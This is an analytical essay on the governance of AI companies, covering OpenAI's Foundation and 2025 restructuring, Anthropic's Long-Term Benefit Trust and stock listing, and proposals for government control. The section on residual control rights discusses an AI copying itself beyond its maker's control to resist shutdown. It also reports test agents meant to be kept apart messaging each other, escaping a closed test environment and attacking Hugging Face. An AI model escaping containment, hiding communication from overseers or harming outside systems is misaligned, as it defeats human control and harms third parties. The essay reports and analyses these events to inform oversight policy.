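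Aprill worries about the overlap between the boards because, for someone who sits on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But even with separate boards, the Foundation would still have a large financial interest in OpenAI to consider. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), that interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. Its giving has since grown, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the eight months to December 2026.

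If a delayed product cut the value of its equity by only 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion, about 34 times what it gave away in 2025. Kolter and Christiano face that trade-off as much as the directors who sit on both boards. Fried and Reiter add that the directors have a more personal motive, because they decide which causes receive the money and so lose influence when they sacrifice profit. They suggest that completely separating the boards might not help, because commercial directors with no role in the Foundation would probably also feel less attached to its mission.

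The Foundation's grants serve the mission too, and a richer charity can do more good, but this argument lets a director defend almost any profitable decision as good for humanity. Fried and Reiter contrast OpenAI with the Hershey chocolate company, whose controlling trust exists to fund a school. The trust's mission depends on the company's profits, so trustees and investors want much the same thing. OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profit, which is a real legal difference. But a foundation that plans to fund its grants from one enormous shareholding has strong reasons to behave like the Hershey trust.

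Directors with no shares in OpenAI can also profit from its growth through their interests in other companies. *OpenAI Report Card* points to evidence from the Musk trial that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring agreement. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

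### Directors who do too much

Tallarita fears that profit will lead directors to do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this risk but argue that directors whom investors cannot remove may also do too much. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians". The worst outcome is "double trouble", in which the guardians hurt investors and also set back the mission as the guardians understand it.

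Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and kept control of operations and finance, but agreed to a board dominated by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

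In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. They said that selling ice cream in Israel was inconsistent with their mission. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently.

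Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors by firing Altman. He then returned. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports had described as among the most concerned with safety, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". They recognise that the directors may have fired Altman for other reasons, but argue that the damage was the same.

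The argument is stronger for Ben & Jerry's than for OpenAI. After a bad weekend, OpenAI's investors did extremely well. The Foundation's 26% share was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $540 billion. That is several times its value when the board fired Altman. The departures of Murati and Sutskever are also ambiguous evidence, because they left when Altman was running the company again and might have stayed if the board had won.

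In both cases the mission suffered because the guardians lost. Fried and Reiter call these directors "fully insulated" because investors had no legal means of removing them, but Unilever and OpenAI's employees beat them anyway. The same events could support the opposite lesson, that guardians need more power or should choose fights they can win. Letting investors remove the guardians could have saved either mission only by discouraging them from acting.

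The sample is also small, because Fried and Reiter found only three companies with both profit-seeking investors and guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no such investors, and Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies depend on profits to fund their missions. These exclusions are reasonable, but two failures cannot show how often such boards fail, especially when one of the two worked for 20 years. Fried also discloses that one of these disputes led to private work for him as an expert witness related to arbitration, but he does not say which dispute.

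Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current directors to repeat the 2023 crisis soon. OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently from their predecessors, and engineers could take any project the board blocked to another company. Competitors have also caught up, so restraint at OpenAI alone would do less good. The risk grows over time because nobody can predict who will be on the board later. Fried and Reiter write that nobody in 2000 would have imagined Ben & Jerry's directors fighting Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

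### Anthropic's trust and its override clause

Anthropic created a separate trust for its directors to answer to. According to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their successors and have no financial stake in the company. It elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

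Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no fortune to protect. Its purposes include stockholders' returns as well as the good of humanity, so its trustees never have to ignore profit and, as Fried and Reiter point out, could always put it first. The directors now answer to the trustees, but the trustees' motives pose the same problem that the directors' did. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

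In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees have plenty of cognitive distance from Anthropic's developers, perhaps too much to challenge them on technical questions.

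To have a majority, the trust must also fill the four board seats it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October that one of them was vacant. That left the board with the trust's three directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break any tie.

From the start, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal advisers called this "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic had still not published the exact figure when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. The post by loops found no supermajority clause in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in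 the trust agreement, which is not public.

Fried and Reiter call the clause a "kill switch" and approve of it. They expect it to discourage the trust's directors from acting unreasonably. They doubt that investors would use it when humanity was actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism. But in a dispute, investors and trustees would probably disagree about whether the danger was real. Investors who sincerely thought the trustees were exaggerating would feel free to remove them.

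Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote, according to a passage Lichtenberg quotes. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of shares that votes only on limited matters.

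Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, a clause that its designers presented as protection for stockholders now mainly gives power to the founders and staff. One advantage for the mission is that outside investors could not abolish the trust by themselves just because safety was costing them money. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and their special share carries no right to profits. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

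Until then, people close to the chief executive hold the override. Anthropic's employees include superstakeholders like those who defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave, and they now also have a formal vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the staff wanted him back, his co-founders and employees could overrule the trust without threatening to resign.

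## Why Tallarita says government must take over

Tallarita thinks a company could not handle the risk of an AI catastrophe even if it fixed everything that went wrong at OpenAI in 2023. This would be true even if its directors cared about the mission and understood the technology, and neither investors nor staff could push them out. His reason comes from the theory of incomplete contracts, much of which was developed by Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift.

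### Residual control rights and the shutdown problem

Every long-term contract is incomplete because nobody can list everything that might happen. Corporate governance deals with the gaps by giving someone residual control rights, which are the rights to decide what to do with an asset in situations the contracts did not foresee. The asset's owner usually holds these rights, and in a company the board exercises them.

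Suppose a paint maker buys solvent from a chemical plant under a ten-year contract that sets the price, quantity and purity. In the fourth year, a chemist finds that the plant is leaking poison into the groundwater, which the contract doesn't address. The plant's owner can shut it down without renegotiating the contract. She tells the operators to close the valves, and the leak stops that afternoon. Lawyers can settle later who pays for the missing solvent.

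Her right was useful because she found out in time and the plant shut down when ordered to. With an advanced AI system, either condition might fail. The board might learn of a danger only after the system had done the damage. Or it might know of the danger and order a shutdown, but the system might keep running, perhaps because it had copied itself to computers the company did not control. Better reporting would help with the first problem but not the second. Tallarita worries mainly about the second. "[W]hat happens if the AI becomes uncontrollable?" he asks in a passage quoted in Jotwell, and he expects the company to struggle to turn it off.

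OpenAI has already been late to discover a serious problem. In July 2026, models it was testing broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, has assembled a timeline of the incident. AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI then took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

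When OpenAI's repairs erased their message board, the agents found another channel within days. But the timeline records no case of the agents continuing after OpenAI ordered them to stop. People with the authority to halt the tests either did not know enough or did not think it necessary. It is still a prediction that a system will defy a determined attempt to shut it down.

Tallarita proposes "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He says good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", but he wants the government to take over quickly. He repeated in his 2024 essay that there was "little doubt" government must play a crucial role.

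Giving the US government the power to shut down an AI system would achieve little by itself, because a system that ignores its maker's board would presumably ignore a government department too. Nuclear and biological controls work because they apply before anything goes wrong. Governments restrict who may hold enriched uranium or dangerous pathogens, and inspect the places that hold them, because they cannot count on containing the consequences afterwards. For AI, the equivalent would be deciding which systems a company may train and with what precautions. The comparison is imperfect because a thief can copy a trained model but not uranium. However, training the most advanced models still takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

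### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 combined private governance with public supervision. The company had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it dropped this plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

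The commercial company became a public benefit corporation, so its board generally decides for itself how to weigh profit against the mission. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), conference slides by the corporate law scholar Stavros Gadinis.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of voting shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. According to Not For Private Gain, others can also remove directors, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

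The most unusual conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concern safety. On "safety and security issues", the commercial directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand precautions, including halting a release, even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

| Condition | Who can enforce it | Public record |
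|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the commercial directors | The Foundation, through its Class N shares; both attorneys general | The Foundation still holds the shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; both attorneys general | No known court action |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee, through a contract between the Foundation and the company; both attorneys general, if OpenAI weakens the power | Two formal requests for delay, no known halt |
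| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Both attorneys general | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission | California's attorney general | No known notice |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | California's attorney general | No report by September 2026 |

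California has the clearest route to court because it signed an agreement with OpenAI. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Delaware issued a statement of no objection that relied on OpenAI's commitments. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to ask a court to intervene. Bracy says California has confirmed that it is still investigating OpenAI, but not what the investigation is about. The public has no comparable right to go to court. TIME found no obvious way for outsiders to sue the board of Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, for neglecting its mission.

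Some of these protections are weaker than they look. California's 21 days give it time to object, but it would have to persuade a judge to block the change. The safety committee may halt a release but isn't required to. An attorney general could sue if OpenAI took away that power, but would have a much harder case against the committee for approving a dangerous model.

There is no public record of the committee halting a release outright. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is some evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on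 the business. But people outside OpenAI don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, which makes the testimony weaker evidence.

In the best-documented case of restraint, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), which does not mention the safety committee. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. These decisions are evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts profit first. But Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1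 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but objects to leaving that choice to a private company.

The committee may also lack the means to catch what the staff miss. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so the power to halt releases would not have stopped it. The committee's wider authority over model development might have, but there is no public information on whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

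### Better contracts and existing law

Gatti shares Tallarita's doubt that boards with wide discretion will pursue social goals. He argues that unless someone finds a better way to reward managers for doing so, the only workable approach is to write more specific contracts and leave boards less to decide. He suggests directors appointed by stakeholders, perhaps with a veto over sensitive matters; a right for some stakeholders to sue on the company's behalf; or "green pills", commitments that cost a company money if it breaks its climate promises. He worries about who would negotiate for society, since corporate lawyers work for managers and investors.

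In 2025 two attorneys general did negotiate for society, and their conditions are far more specific than OpenAI's original rules. The conditions still leave a large gap, because the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both depend on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, which OpenAI has not publicly defined.

Companies can also respond to enforceable promises by promising less. Under SB 53, a California law on AI safety, a company faces penalties if it breaks its own published framework. Not For Private Gain describes the document OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with that law as a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. In the older framework, OpenAI commits to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities, and the rules cover models used only inside the company. The newer document omits that commitment and deals largely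 with models released to outsiders. Even a contract with stronger commitments would not fully answer Tallarita, because he warns about situations that nobody thought to cover.

Gadinis argues that corporate law already serves as AI law because companies make the most important decisions about training, testing and release. A company's corporate form determines who makes those decisions. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which requires them to monitor risks that are "mission-critical" to the business.

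He thinks this last duty is growing. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user and awarded about $6 million. Gadinis reasons that once juries start holding companies liable for unsafe design, a board can no longer treat users' safety as an ordinary business risk.

But Gadinis accepts that a company can learn from these rules "where the fences stand" and not "which way to walk". One of his own examples illustrates this. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged the company to notify the authorities. OpenAI's leaders only deactivated the account, because the case did not meet their internal threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat. The user went on to commit the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada in February 2026. The company knew about the danger and could have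 acted on it, but it followed its own rule. Seven lawsuits have followed, and they may change how the company handles the next such case.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, criticizes OpenAI's new form more pointedly. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and the form makes it hard for investors to sue directors for giving up some profit. OpenAI began as a charity that wanted to make room for profit, so the same protection covers directors who give up some of the mission. Delaware law also lets a company shield its directors from damages for careless decisions, and Muchin Goldblatt argues that this covers the decisions a mission-controlled company most needs to police.

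The mission-only rule answers part of this, since it leaves directors nothing to balance on safety. His argument is strongest for decisions outside that rule, such as how fast to grow, what to sell and whom to sell it to. He expects the damage to come from steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal review. A company can become less careful through many hiring and budget decisions without asking any committee to approve a dangerous release.

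### What listed companies owe the public

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She finds that all three, despite their very different legal structures, resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". Her advance summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), proposes that advocates use the tools that come with a stock market listing, namely shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on public companies.

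Activism looks weak at Anthropic, where outside shareholders can embarrass the founders but cannot outvote them. Securities law offers more, but only against claims that someone can check. Gadinis cites a judge who let investors sue over a statement that General Motors' Cruise cars drove with the "human out of the loop", when remote operators were stepping in every four or five miles. Courts dismissed Tesla's claim that its technology was "absurdly safe" as sales talk. Investors could therefore sue an AI company for skipping a test it had promised to run before every release, but probably not for breaking a promise to benefit humanity. As with SB 53, cautious lawyers would advise the company to promise less.

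### When the state wants fewer limits

Tallarita looks to government to restrain companies. In early 2026 the US government put pressure on a company to drop restraints of its own.

Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted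 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

That ability is close to what economists call residual control. Tallarita fears that nobody will be able to exercise it over an advanced AI system. In this case, the government objected because a company could still exercise it.

The dispute does not refute Tallarita's argument, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer and a safety agency created by Congress would have a different job. But a government that takes charge of AI safety may well exempt its own uses. He should have seen this problem in his own comparison with nuclear weapons, since the governments that worked hardest to stop their spread kept large arsenals themselves.

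Muchin Goldblatt treats the confrontation as a stress test of corporate governance. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but "did not visibly resist" the government's demands, while Anthropic did. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. One episode is weak evidence, since the companies differed in other ways and OpenAI might have objected in private. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed its Pentagon contract. If Muchin Goldblatt is right, though, the limits held because of who happened to be running Anthropic, and both corporate governance and public regulation are supposed to reduce that dependence on individual leaders.

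### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not enacted the kind of controls Tallarita called for three years ago. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

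Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said his priorities for the next Congress included a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

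Amodei's plan fits Tallarita's diagnosis fairly closely. Evaluators inside a company could have noticed the agents' messages before July, and a power to block training can be used before a system that might disobey exists. The Sanders and Casar bill relies less on anyone's judgment about a particular model, but it would forbid systems that might have been safe. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would end up controlling its own regulator. The objection has some force because Amodei runs one of the companies, but his plan would also give the government a power to stop Anthropic that Anthropic's public shareholders do not have.
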